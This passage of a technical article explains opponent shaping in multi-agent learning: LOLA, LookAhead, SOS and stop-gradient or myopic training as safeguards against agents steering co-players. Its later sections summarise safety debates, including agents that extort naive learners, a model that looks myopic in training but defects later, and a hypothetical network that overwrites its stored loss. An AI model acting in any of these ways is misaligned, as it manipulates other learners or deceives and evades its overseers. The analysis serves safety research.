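# Stop-gradients and naive-learner training as safeguards against AI systems that shape other learners

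## Naive learners, learning-aware agents and the proposed safeguard

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI systems, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned it reward. Because they all learn at once, each agent's behaviour affects what the others learn. For example, a pricing program that undercuts its rivals changes the data on which the rivals' programs train, and so changes their later prices. An agent can therefore gain by responding well to its co-players (the other learning agents) as they are, or by behaving in ways that steer their learning to its advantage. Researchers call this steering opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" shares some of the agent's interests.

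Shaping may be harmless, as when an agent returns favours and its co-players learn to be helpful, but it may also amount to manipulation, especially when the co-player is a person or a weaker system. One proposed safeguard removes the training signal for shaping. Developers would either block the gradient (the direction in which a learning algorithm adjusts an agent's parameters) that runs through the co-players' learning, or train the agent as if its co-players were fixed. However, agents trained this way often settle into outcomes that are bad for all of them. Researchers mostly study both effects in one small repeated game.

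### Two learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the co-player's second.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, the most common payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma in the literature are 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. This ordering creates the dilemma. Because twice 3 is more than 5 plus 0, the players also cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Much of the machine-learning work uses prison terms instead. *Learning with Opponent-Learning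 Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the shaping method LOLA, sets the payoffs at 0, -1, -2 and -3, in the same order. These meet the same conditions but are not a rescaling of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so scores from one version do not convert into the other.

In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the iterated game, the players meet repeatedly, and a move can depend on earlier rounds. The simplest policies of this kind are memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities specify such a policy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four joint outcomes (both cooperated, only the co-player defected, only the agent defected, both defected). If the agent always defects, all five are zero. Tit-for-tat,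 which opens with cooperation and then copies the co-player's last move, has the value 1 for the first round and 1, 0, 1, 0 for the four outcomes.

A player that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent gets 3 per round. One that switches permanently to defection gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, and one that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 2.5, from alternating payoffs of 5 and 0. If later rounds are weighted heavily enough, cooperation is the best response, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Two players that always defect are also in equilibrium. The equilibrium that two learners reach depends on how they learn.

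Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the parameters that fix the two policies, and $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for agent 1's expected total reward, with later rounds discounted. With memory-one policies researchers can calculate this exactly; in larger games the agents estimate it from sampled play. A naive learner repeats the update

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

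where $\delta$ is the step size and $\nabla_{\theta^1}$ means the gradient with respect to the agent's own parameters only. The co-player's $\theta^2$ enters as a constant. If the co-player is also learning, that constant is out of date as soon as both have taken their steps.

A naive learner still responds to how its co-player reacts within a match. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, for example, $V^1$ already includes the retaliation, and following the gradient can lead to cooperation. The formula leaves out any change in $\theta^2$ itself.

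Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time, regardless of earlier moves. They average 2.25 points a round. Neither reacts to the other, so each would gain 1.5 points a round by defecting, and each gradient points towards defection after every outcome, even when the co-player has cooperated. As both cooperate less, the gain from defecting shrinks, but it never falls below 1 point. If an agent instead copied its co-player's last move, the co-player would have a reason to learn to cooperate. The agent would benefit from that learning, but its update ignores it. Foerster and colleagues found that randomly initialised naive learners end in mutual defection with high probability.

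### What learning-awareness adds

The training of a learning-aware agent takes into account that its co-players learn. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) separates two effects of doing so, anticipation and shaping. In anticipation, the agent computes its gradient at the parameters the co-player will have after the co-player's next step. In shaping, the agent moves towards policies that steer the co-player's next step in a helpful direction. For instance, an agent that reliably punishes defection tilts the co-player's gradient towards cooperation. The agent may lose a little reward while the co-player learns and regain it later.

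Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, sort the existing methods by how they obtain this signal. LOLA and its descendants model the co-player's update explicitly and differentiate through it. Other methods train the agent to maximise its lifetime return, meaning its reward summed over many matches, during which the co-player updates its policy. These methods don't need the derivative of anyone's learning rule. If something the agent does in the first match leads the co-player to behave well in the tenth, the agent gets credit because the reward from the tenth match is part of its return.

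### The stop-gradient operation

Training software computes derivatives by recording each step of a calculation and then applying the chain rule backwards through the record. A stop-gradient leaves a quantity's value as it is but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, a one-line example is

`y = x * x.detach()`

When x is 3, y is 9 with or without the call. The derivative of x squared at that point is 6, but the software reports 3 because the second factor is held constant. According to PyTorch's reference page, *torch.Tensor.detach*, the result of the call "will never require gradient". Google's TensorFlow library has the same operation under the name `stop_gradient`, and its documentation page, *tf.stop_gradient*, recommends it wherever a programmer needs to compute a value but treat it as a constant.

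A stop-gradient makes the agent's own update treat the co-player as fixed, but the co-player still learns from whatever the agent does. Most reinforcement learning also gives a stop-gradient nothing to detach, because it treats co-players as part of the environment and computes no derivative through their learning.

### Three measures under one name

People may use "removing the gradient through the other agent" to describe quite different interventions. These interventions fail in different circumstances, so it helps to label each with a letter.

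Measure (a) is a stop-gradient on the co-player's predicted learning step. A LOLA agent evaluates its reward at $\theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2$, where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the step it predicts for the co-player. That step depends on $\theta^1$ because the co-player learns from playing against agent 1, and LOLA differentiates through this dependence. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, applied a stop-gradient to $\Delta\theta^2$ and called the result LookAhead. A LookAhead agent still takes the co-player's predicted step into account, but its gradient no longer includes its own influence on that step. The measure only makes sense for agents with such a prediction built in.

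Measure (b) is naive-learner training. The agent makes no prediction of the co-player's learning, and the return that counts towards each update ends before that learning can affect it. The difference in set-up between a naive learner and a shaper can be small. In the experiments in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the two use the same kind of language model and differ in when the researchers total up the reward. They play games of 20 rounds, and the naive learner updates after every episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of a longer trial, after its opponent has updated several times.

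That makes (b) a property of the whole training process, and an outer loop can undo it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained learners that optimised only immediate reward inside population-based training, in which an outer procedure periodically overwrites the worst performers with copies of the best. The outer procedure could favour learners that had changed their own future data to their advantage, although no single learner's update rewarded this. Their test case was a prisoner's dilemma against the agent's own past self, so applying the result to co-players is an analogy, though a close one. A developer who picks among finished agents by their scores over many matches would be running a similar outer loop.

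Measure (c) withholds the memory or information from which an agent could infer a co-player's learning. Withholding only the co-player's parameters offers limited protection. Foerster and colleagues let LOLA agents estimate those parameters from observed play and tested them in the Coin Game, where an agent loses two points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Agents with access to the true parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that had to estimate them did so about 60% of the time, while naive learners collected coins indiscriminately. A stricter version of (c) would also remove the record of past play.

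Even then, training may still reward shaping. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while the extorter keeps the larger share of the gains, and a memory-one policy is enough to carry it out. Training that counts lifetime return can select such a policy even if the agent never tracks what its co-player has learned. The converse gap affects (a) and (b). Weis and colleagues gave agents the full history of an episode and trained them with standard reinforcement learning. Shaping still appeared because the co-players adapted within the episode, where all of the reward counts.

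### The dispute

The argument for removing the signal comes from AI safety. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a content recommender that can score well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of serving the tastes they have. Fixing this through the reward would require someone to specify which tastes people ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues would rather train the agent so that it has no incentive to influence users' tastes. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Another learner's policy seems to fit this definition, certainly if the learner is human. The reasoning is that an agent with no training signal for steering others will not learn to manipulate them.

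This is weaker than a guarantee of no influence, as its proponents acknowledge. Krueger and colleagues distinguish hiding an incentive from prohibiting a behaviour, since the behaviour may still occur incidentally when the incentive is hidden. They often prefer hiding the incentive, because they think people should be able to change their minds on hearing a good argument. Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the incentive leads to safe outcomes only where undirected side effects are unlikely to do damage, a condition they call stability. This condition seems to fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where two naive learners drive each other's scores down to 1 point a round although neither has any incentive to influence the other's learning.

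The cooperative-AI case starts from that failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* argues that society loses out if continually adapting agents settle on mutual defection, and presents shaping as a way for self-interested learners to escape it. Weis and colleagues, summarising earlier work, explain that the best strategy against a naive learner is to extort it, which already requires the learner to cooperate more. When two agents capable of extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation and neither can keep the larger share. On this account, the safety case would delete the signal that leads self-interested agents out of mutual defection.

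Advocates of shaping acknowledge the danger. The same article reports that M-FOS, a shaping method that needs no differentiable model of the co-player, learned to extort naive learners without any special encouragement. When the researchers changed its objective to the average reward of all players, it cooperated fully with them. Changing the objective is an alternative to the safeguard, but it requires specifying the right reward, which Farquhar and colleagues doubt is possible for delicate things. The article also treats naive learners as unsafe to deploy because others can exploit them. The safeguard protects the co-players, but used alone it leaves the agent open to this exploitation.

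Much depends on whether training can separate the signal for teaching reciprocity from the signal for exploitation. In LOLA, the same term provides both. Whether it produces fair cooperation or extortion depends on the co-player, and an equally capable shaper is very different from a person who adapts slowly. The essay *Partial Agency* describes the tension in general terms. It classes attempts to secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as efforts to remove barriers to an agent's influence, and attempts to prevent manipulation as efforts to add them.

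### How far anyone has proposed this

The proposal to use stop-gradients and naive-learner training as a safeguard in multi-agent systems is largely an inference from two lines of research that had other aims. The safety argument grew out of work on myopic training, which rewards an agent only for near-term results. Krueger and colleagues studied learners that alter their own data, and their prisoner's dilemma has no second agent. Farquhar and colleagues wrote about a single agent and its users. They mention an "ecosystem of agents" once, in a list of reasons why a designer might choose not to reward an agent for some part of the state. *Partial Agency* uses the word "stop-gradients" to describe an agent that ignores how other players respond to its known strategy, but the essay is conceptual and recommends no training method.

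The opponent-shaping literature uses stop-gradients, but not for safety. Letcher and colleagues wanted learning that converges, and they regarded the loss of shaping in LookAhead as a defect to repair. Measure (a) therefore has an exact definition and a record of experiments, but its use against manipulation is an extrapolation. Measure (b) is closer to an existing safety proposal, since it is myopic training with the horizon set at the co-player's next update. The closest existing technique to measure (c) is probably what Krueger and colleagues call context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of an environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it has caused. It worked in their simplest tests but failed in their simulation of content recommendation.

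## What a stop-gradient removes from the learning rule

A LOLA agent follows a gradient with three terms, and a stop-gradient on the co-player's predicted step removes one of them. Most papers on the subject have agents minimise losses instead of maximising rewards, so let $L^1=-V^1$ and $L^2=-V^2$, and let both agents learn at rate $\alpha$.

### Deriving the three terms

A naive co-player is about to take the step

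$$\Delta\theta^2=-\alpha\,\nabla_2L^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

where $\nabla_2$ means the gradient with respect to $\theta^2$. Agent 1 predicts this step and minimises its loss at the place where the co-player will be:

$$L^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2).$$

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion turns this into

$$L^1+(\nabla_2L^1)^\top\Delta\theta^2,$$

which is agent 1's present loss plus the change that the co-player's step will cause. Agent 1 then differentiates with respect to its own parameters. In the second part both factors depend on $\theta^1$, so the product rule gives two terms there, and the full gradient, as Letcher and colleagues write it, is

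$$\underbrace{\nabla_1L^1}_{\text{naive}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_{21}L^1)^\top\Delta\theta^2}_{\text{anticipation}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_1\Delta\theta^2)^\top\nabla_2L^1}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

The symbol $\nabla_{21}$ means differentiating first with respect to $\theta^2$ and then with respect to $\theta^1$.

The naive term is the slope of agent 1's loss with the co-player's parameters held fixed. The anticipation term corrects that slope for the co-player's next learning step, which it takes as given. In the shaping term, $\nabla_1\Delta\theta^2$ measures how the co-player's step would change if agent 1's parameters were slightly different, and $\nabla_2L^1$ measures how agent 1's loss changes with the co-player's parameters. The product of these two factors is the training signal that teaches agent 1 to steer the co-player's learning.

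*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* illustrates the difference with an ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split $10 either evenly or 8 to 2 in its own favour. The responder always accepts the even split but may refuse the uneven one, and then both get nothing. Two dollars is better than nothing, so the responder's naive gradient always points towards accepting more uneven offers. Anticipation cannot change that direction, because accepting $2 beats refusing it whatever the proposer does next. The shaping term can reverse the gradient because it accounts for how refusals affect what the proposer learns. The proposer earns more from even splits once the responder accepts fewer than five in eight of the uneven ones, so refusing more often gives the proposer a reason to learn to split evenly. In parts of the parameter space, the responder's LOLA gradient points towards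 refusal if the responder assumes that the proposer takes a large enough learning step.

Substituting the formula for $\Delta\theta^2$ shows how closely the last two terms resemble each other:

$$\text{anticipation}=-\alpha(\nabla_{21}L^1)^\top\nabla_2L^2,\qquad \text{shaping}=-\alpha(\nabla_{21}L^2)^\top\nabla_2L^1.$$

The two terms differ only in that the losses have swapped places. *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018) points out that if the agents share one loss, the terms are equal and LOLA is LookAhead with a doubled prediction. The terms are also equal in a two-player zero-sum game, because substituting $L^2=-L^1$ into both expressions gives the same result. In both kinds of game, removing the shaping term with a stop-gradient halves the correction to the naive gradient but doesn't change its direction. The two terms can point in different directions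 only in mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The size of the term that the stop-gradient removes also depends on the look-ahead rate, which is the learning rate that the designer has agent 1 assume for its co-player. Agent 1 multiplies its whole gradient by its own learning rate, so if both rates are $\alpha$, the shaping term enters the update with a factor of $\alpha^2$ and nearly vanishes when $\alpha$ is small. Letcher therefore suggests setting the look-ahead rate higher than the co-player's true learning rate. At a look-ahead rate near zero, LOLA, LookAhead and naive learning are almost the same algorithm.

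### LookAhead: prediction without steering

With the symbol $\bot$ for a stop-gradient, the modified agent minimises

$$L^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\bot\Delta\theta^2).$$

The software now takes $\nabla_1\Delta\theta^2$ to be zero, and the shaping term disappears with it. The anticipation term survives because it uses the step's value and never its derivative. What remains is LookAhead:

$$\nabla_1L^1+(\nabla_{21}L^1)^\top\Delta\theta^2.$$

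$\bot$ is an instruction to the software. Letcher notes that it is not a proper mathematical operation, since a function equal to $f$ everywhere must also have $f$'s gradient. In ordinary mathematics, one gets the same result by computing the predicted step from frozen copies of both agents' current parameters. Zhang and Lesser published the rule in this form in 2010, before LOLA existed, and proved that it converges to Nash equilibria in games with two players and two actions.

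| Method | Naive term | Anticipation term | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | kept | absent | absent |
| LookAhead | kept | kept | absent |
| LOLA as first published | kept | absent | kept |
| LOLA with the full gradient | kept | kept | kept |

The third row is there because Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term to study shaping. A stop-gradient on the predicted step reduces their version to naive learning and the full version to LookAhead. From here on, LOLA means the full version.

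The second row matters most for the safeguard. Measure (a), the stop-gradient, removes only the shaping term, while measure (b), naive-learner training, also removes the anticipation term. An agent trained with the stop-gradient can therefore predict a co-player's learning and prepare for it without being trained to steer it. LookAhead also makes a more accurate assumption about timing than LOLA. When both agents update at once, the co-player's next step depends on agent 1's current parameters, which agent 1 can no longer change, so any influence arrives one step later. LOLA's gradient treats that influence as immediate, which Letcher considers a good approximation as long as the steps are small.

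The anticipation term is useful in itself because it can make learning converge where naive learning diverges. Take the zero-sum game with losses $xy$ and $-xy$, where agent 1 sets $x$ and agent 2 sets $y$. This is a form of matching pennies, with its equilibrium at $x=y=0$. Letcher and colleagues show that each naive step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\alpha^2$, so the agents spiral outwards. The same calculation for LookAhead gives a factor of $1-\alpha^2+\alpha^4$. At a learning rate of $\alpha=0.1$, the factor is 1.01 for naive learners and 0.9901 for LookAhead agents, which therefore spiral inwards. However, *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games* (2019) warns that if an agent looks too far ahead, the gradient it computes against the co-player's forecast strategy deviates from the gradient against the co-player's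 actual strategy, and learning may fail to converge.

An algorithm's name is not a reliable guide to whether it contains a shaping term. Schäfer and Anandkumar introduced Competitive Gradient Descent in 2019 and claimed that its linearised form coincides with LOLA. In *COLA* (2022), Willi, Letcher and colleagues proved that the linearised form coincides with LookAhead and does no shaping. A developer applying or auditing measure (a) would have to check the derivative itself.

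### Why LOLA can leave a fixed point

A fixed point is a setting of the parameters at which every agent's naive gradient is zero. Let $\xi$ be the list of all the agents' naive gradients and $H$ the matrix of its derivatives. The fixed point is stable if $H$ is positive semi-definite there, which roughly means that if the agents' parameters are jointly shifted a little, naive gradient steps do not move them further away. Letcher and colleagues prefer stable fixed points to Nash equilibria because gradient methods ought to avoid some equilibria. For example, if one player controls $x$, the other controls $y$, and both have the loss $xy$, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, but both losses fall without limit as one player increases its number and the other decreases its own.

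At any fixed point the naive term is zero by definition, and the anticipation term is zero because the co-player's predicted step is zero. The shaping term contains neither quantity. It contains $\nabla_2L^1$, the effect of the co-player's parameters on agent 1's loss, which need not be zero at a fixed point. So a LOLA agent may move away from a point where no agent could improve alone, expecting the co-player to give way.

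A stop-gradient fixes this. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges locally to stable fixed points in every differentiable game, with any number of players, if the learning rate is small enough. They also prove that, from random starting points, it almost surely avoids strict saddles, which are fixed points where $H$ has an eigenvalue with a negative real part. The proofs assume that $H$ is invertible at the fixed point and that the losses are three times differentiable.

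To estimate how small the learning rate must be, Letcher generated a million random matrices $H$ for games with two to five players and searched for the rate below which the proof's central condition holds. The median was 0.19 and the lowest was 0.03, so a rate around 0.1 would often be small enough.

"Locally" means that the agents must start near the fixed point. The theorem also gives no guarantee in games without a stable fixed point, and Letcher constructs one in which LookAhead diverges to infinite losses. Even a stable fixed point may not be a good outcome, since LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

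LOLA has no general guarantee of this kind, but Letcher proves local convergence for it in two-player zero-sum games and in fully cooperative games. These are exactly the games in which its shaping and anticipation terms coincide.

### The partial stop-gradient and SOS

Letcher and colleagues wanted LookAhead's stability without losing the shaping, so they made the stop-gradient adjustable. Their partial stop-gradient leaves the predicted step's value alone and multiplies its derivative by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Let $\xi_0$ be the LookAhead gradients of all agents together and $S$ their shaping terms. The agents then follow

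$$\xi_p=\xi_0+p\,S,$$

which is LookAhead at $p=0$ and LOLA at $p=1$. No constant setting in between solves the problem. Any fixed $p$ above zero still moves the agents off fixed points, and a $p$ small enough to make the movement negligible also makes the shaping negligible.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) instead recalculates $p$ at every learning step. It computes two upper limits and uses the smaller.

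The first limit keeps the combined gradient from opposing LookAhead. If $S$ and $\xi_0$ point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product $\langle S,\xi_0\rangle$ is not negative, then $p_1=1$. Otherwise

$$p_1=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{a\,\lVert\xi_0\rVert^2}{|\langle S,\xi_0\rangle|}\right\},$$

where $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The shaping terms can then cancel at most a fraction $a$ of LookAhead's progress along its own direction.

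The second limit phases out shaping near fixed points. When the norm of the naive gradients, $\lVert\xi\rVert$, is below a constant $b$, the rule sets $p_2=\lVert\xi\rVert^2$, which goes to zero as the agents approach a fixed point. Otherwise, $p_2=1$.

The first limit ensures that if SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game and not to another point created by the shaping terms. The second ensures that SOS converges locally to stable fixed points for small learning rates, as LookAhead does. SOS also avoids strict saddles almost surely. These guarantees hold for any $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, although Letcher found that performance in games like the iterated prisoner's dilemma depended on a small $b$.

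As first defined, SOS needs a single value of $p$ computed from every agent's gradients, and a developer who controls only one agent does not have all of those gradients. Letcher describes a variant in which each agent applies both limits to its own part of the gradient, and argues that the guarantees still hold. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* uses this variant.

SOS is a weaker safeguard than LookAhead because it removes the incentive to steer other learners only when steering threatens convergence. Otherwise it leaves the incentive at full strength. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS behaves much like LOLA.

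### The tandem game at a learning rate of 0.1

Letcher and colleagues illustrate the harm that shaping can do with two riders who sit on a tandem facing opposite ways. They pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, where negative numbers mean pedalling backwards, and their losses are

$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

The squared term rewards coordination, since the tandem moves smoothly only if one rider pedals backwards while the other pedals forwards. The last term rewards each rider for pedalling forwards.

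Let $s=x+y$. Each agent's naive gradient is $2s-2$, so at a learning rate of 0.1 agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will take the step $\Delta y=-0.2(s-1)$. The cross-derivative $\nabla_{21}L^1$ is 2, which makes the anticipation term $-0.4(s-1)$. The derivative of the predicted step with respect to $x$ is $-0.2$, and the derivative of $L^1$ with respect to $y$ is $2s$, so the shaping term is their product, $-0.4s$. By symmetry, agent 2 has the same three terms. If the agents start with $x=y$, the two values stay equal, and the results are as follows.

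| Rule | Each player's gradient | Rests at $x+y$ | Loss for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | $2(s-1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| LookAhead | $1.6(s-1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | $1.2s-1.6$ | 4/3 | 4/9 |

Each player's loss is $1-1=0$ at $x=y=1/2$ and $16/9-4/3=4/9$ at $x=y=2/3$. The three LOLA terms at $x=y=2/3$ are $2/3$, $-2/15$ and $-8/15$, which sum to zero, so the LOLA agents stop there. Removing the shaping term therefore leaves both players better off.

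The LOLA agents overshoot the good outcome because each expects the other to yield. Suppose they are at $s=1$. If agent 1 pushes harder by $\varepsilon$, the push itself does not change its loss to first order, but it expects the co-player to ease off by $0.2\varepsilon$ in response, which would lower its loss by $0.4\varepsilon$. Agent 2 uses the same formula, so both push and neither eases off. They stop only when the loss that a further push would add through poor coordination equals the reduction each expects from the other's concession. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

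They confirmed the calculation in 300 simulated runs at the same learning rate from random starting points. LOLA's losses averaged 4/9 and those of SOS averaged 0. One step from the SOS formula shows how it escapes. At $s=1.2$ with $a=b=0.5$, the value used in those runs, each player's LookAhead gradient is 0.32 and its shaping term is $-0.48$. LOLA adds them to get $-0.16$ and pushes harder still. SOS sets $p=1/3$, gets $+0.16$ and backs off. (Strictly, the convergence theorems do not cover this game, because its fixed points form a line and $H$ is not invertible on it. The direct calculation does not need them.)

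The Taylor expansion is not to blame for the bad outcome. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* solves the game without it and finds that LOLA agents rest at

$$x+y=\frac{1-2\alpha+4\alpha^2}{(1-2\alpha)^2},$$

which is 1.3125 at a rate of 0.1, with a loss of about 0.41 each. A mistaken model of the co-player looks like a better suspect, since each LOLA agent takes the other for a naive learner. In a rescaled version of the tandem game, Letcher let each agent assume that the other was a LOLA agent. Their losses were about 2.4 each, against about 3 for ordinary LOLA and 0 at the symmetric fixed point. Willi and colleagues later settled the matter. They defined update rules as consistent when each agent's rule correctly accounts for the other's, and proved that even consistent shapers need not preserve stable fixed points. Better prediction therefore does not remove the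 problem.

The improvement in the tandem game requires both players to drop the shaping term. If a LOLA agent plays a LookAhead agent with the same learning rate, the formulas in the table have no common resting point. The sum $s$ settles at 8/7 while $x$ keeps rising and $y$ keeps falling by about 0.023 a step, so the LOLA agent's loss falls without limit while the LookAhead agent's rises. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* found that LOLA also exploits SOS in simulations of the tandem game. The choice between LOLA and SOS then becomes a prisoner's dilemma for the people who deploy the agents: both do better if both choose SOS, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses. In such a setting, a developer who was the only one to adopt the stop-gradient would do worse, and rivals would have a reason not to follow.

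A stop-gradient can leave both players worse off even when both adopt it. Letcher considers a game with losses $xy-y$ and $-xy+x$, in which each loss includes a term that only the other player controls. LookAhead agents converge to the origin, where both losses are zero. LOLA agents at a rate of 0.1 converge near $x=-0.077$ and $y=0.115$, with losses of about $-0.12$ and $-0.07$. (The thesis has an algebra error in its formula for $y$, so these figures come from solving its equations directly. Its conclusion that both players gain still holds.) The shaping term, which a stop-gradient would remove, leads each player to lower the other's loss through the term that naive gradients ignore.

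### One update rule with a known co-player

All of this concerns a single update rule, in which agent 1 can differentiate a formula for the co-player's next step. To compute the exact gradient, agent 1 needs the co-player's loss function, parameters and learning rule.

The result also depends on what kind of learner agent 1 assumes its co-player to be. Letcher applied a stop-gradient to the predicted step of a co-player assumed to be a LOLA agent. The modified agents still moved away from fixed points, because the predicted step included the co-player's attempt at shaping and each agent accommodated it. In the tandem game at a rate of 0.1, this rule gives a resting point near $x+y=0.95$ and a loss of about $-0.04$ each, slightly better than LookAhead. A stop-gradient therefore removes agent 1's incentive to steer, but agent 1 may still accommodate a co-player that it expects to steer.

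An agent can also steer things other than its co-player's parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proves a more general version of the decomposition. Suppose agent 1's behaviour affects some internal state of the other party, and that state changes by a differentiable rule. Agent 1's gradient then splits into a direct term, which holds the state constant, and a shaping term, which differentiates through it. If the state is the co-player's parameters and the rule is a naive learning step, the full gradient gives LOLA and the direct term alone gives LookAhead.

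Sane and colleagues instead treat an observer's beliefs as the state. Their agents play hidden-role games in which observers update their beliefs about an agent's role by Bayes' rule after each action. The agent differentiates through several of these updates and learns to hide its role from adversaries or reveal it to allies, depending on which brings more reward. This can happen without any change to the observers' parameters. A stop-gradient on the observers' learning steps would not block the gradient path through their beliefs, so a developer would have to find and block that path separately.

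Blocking derivatives also does nothing against methods that learn to shape from lifetime return, since these need no derivative of the co-player's learning rule.

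## Causal analysis of the incentive to influence other learners

The incentive to steer a co-player can come from something other than a derivative, so to find it in general, a developer has to ask the causal question of whether the agent can raise the reward counted in training by changing what its co-players learn. AI safety researchers have studied this question mostly for single agents and their users, but much of their analysis also applies to co-players.

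### Myopia as a stop-gradient

In the August 2019 post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it and ignores long-term consequences. He suggested that a stop-gradient could implement this by preventing any optimisation beyond that question, and credited the stop-gradient analogy to Scott Garrabrant.

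Hubinger's stop-gradient was meant for a trained model that plans by searching over its own model of the world. It would restrict that search, so the model could predict some part of the world but would not choose plans for their effect on that part. Measure (a) instead restricts the training software, which affects the trained model's plans only indirectly.

In the comments, Hubinger gave the example of a non-myopic model that learns to predict the answers of a person who can consult it. The model might output a blank string, giving up a useful answer now to make the person easier to predict later. It would then have to predict only the person, and not its own contribution as well.

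Hubinger thought agents with stop-gradients might be fairly common. An agent that cares about the state of the world has a reason to correct its beliefs when they don't match the world, but no reason to change the world to match its beliefs. However, a myopic agent might search for a policy and settle on one that is not myopic. He tentatively suggested checking that every policy the agent produces obeys the same restriction. He also thought myopia was not enough for safety on its own. In his view, its main benefit is that a myopic model gains nothing by behaving well now in order to defect later.

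A short time horizon is a cruder form of myopia. Abram Demski, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that a system with a horizon of one second would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the remaining half. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* adds that nobody knows how to choose the limit, because a horizon that is too short makes the system uncompetitive and one that is too long leaves room for deception. Naive-learner training avoids the choice by stopping at the co-player's next update.

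### Partial agency

Demski developed the idea in *Partial Agency*, starting from the Nash equilibrium. Suppose an agent's payoff is $f(a,a^*)$, where $a$ is the strategy it plays and $a^*$ is the strategy that the other players expect and respond to. In equilibrium,

$$a^*=\arg\max_a f(a,a^*).$$

An agent's strategy affects its payoff directly, through its actions, and indirectly, through how other players respond to the strategy. The agent optimises only the direct effect and treats their response as fixed. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a reputation for going straight more often than is sensible in a single round gives others a reason to swerve. An agent that optimises only the direct effect has no reason to build that reputation.

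Demski argues that ordinary training already produces such partial agents. Suppose a neural network could answer one training example slightly worse and thereby make the next one much easier. The loss on the first example penalizes the parameters responsible for the manipulation, but the improvement on the second reinforces whichever parameters exploit the easier example, including those that had no part in making it easy. Parameters that exploit the easier example without contributing to the manipulation avoid the penalty, so they tend to displace the manipulation. Reinforcement learning gives credit across time, but it usually discounts distant rewards and relies on the agent returning to similar situations, so Demski sees a softer form of the same boundary there.

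Rohin Shah proposed a simpler explanation in the comments. Learning algorithms treat their data points as independent draws from one distribution. If each data point is the transcript of a match, the algorithm cannot represent an opponent that changes its policy between matches, so it learns to play as if there were only one match. This describes a naive learner well. Demski replied that independence couldn't be the full explanation, since the free-rider argument also holds for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that does not assume independence.

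On either account, naive-learner training needs no special mechanism to keep the agent from steering its co-players between episodes. Demski was more doubtful about engineered indifference. He had long assumed that attempts to build it would fail, because selection favours agents that use every channel available to them. A selection process that ignores a channel also cannot penalise agents for using it, so "indifference at the level of the selection process", as he put it, does not produce indifferent agents. This doubt seems to apply most to measure (a), which leaves the agent with a working prediction of its co-players' learning. If an outer loop then rewards the results of steering, as population-based training did for Krueger and colleagues, the agent already has much of what it needs to steer.

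Wei Dai raised a further objection in the comments on *Partial Agency*, pointing out that training might produce an inner optimiser, meaning a network that pursues a goal of its own. The goal might be a low number in the memory location that stores its loss. Such a network would answer a wide range of questions well until it was capable enough to exploit a software flaw and overwrite the number, even though no step of the training would have rewarded this.

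Hubinger thought that goal unlikely, because training favours goals that are simple to specify. Dai answered that simpler goals would score worse if the training data were varied enough. Hubinger also worried that an agent with long-term goals can appear myopic during training, and may be simpler to learn than a myopic one. Demski accepted much of this. He expected manipulators to lose eventually if training disfavoured manipulation, but not necessarily within a realistic amount of training, and he did not claim to have solved the problem of inner goals. The exchange offers arguments but no experiments.

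### A graphical test for the incentive

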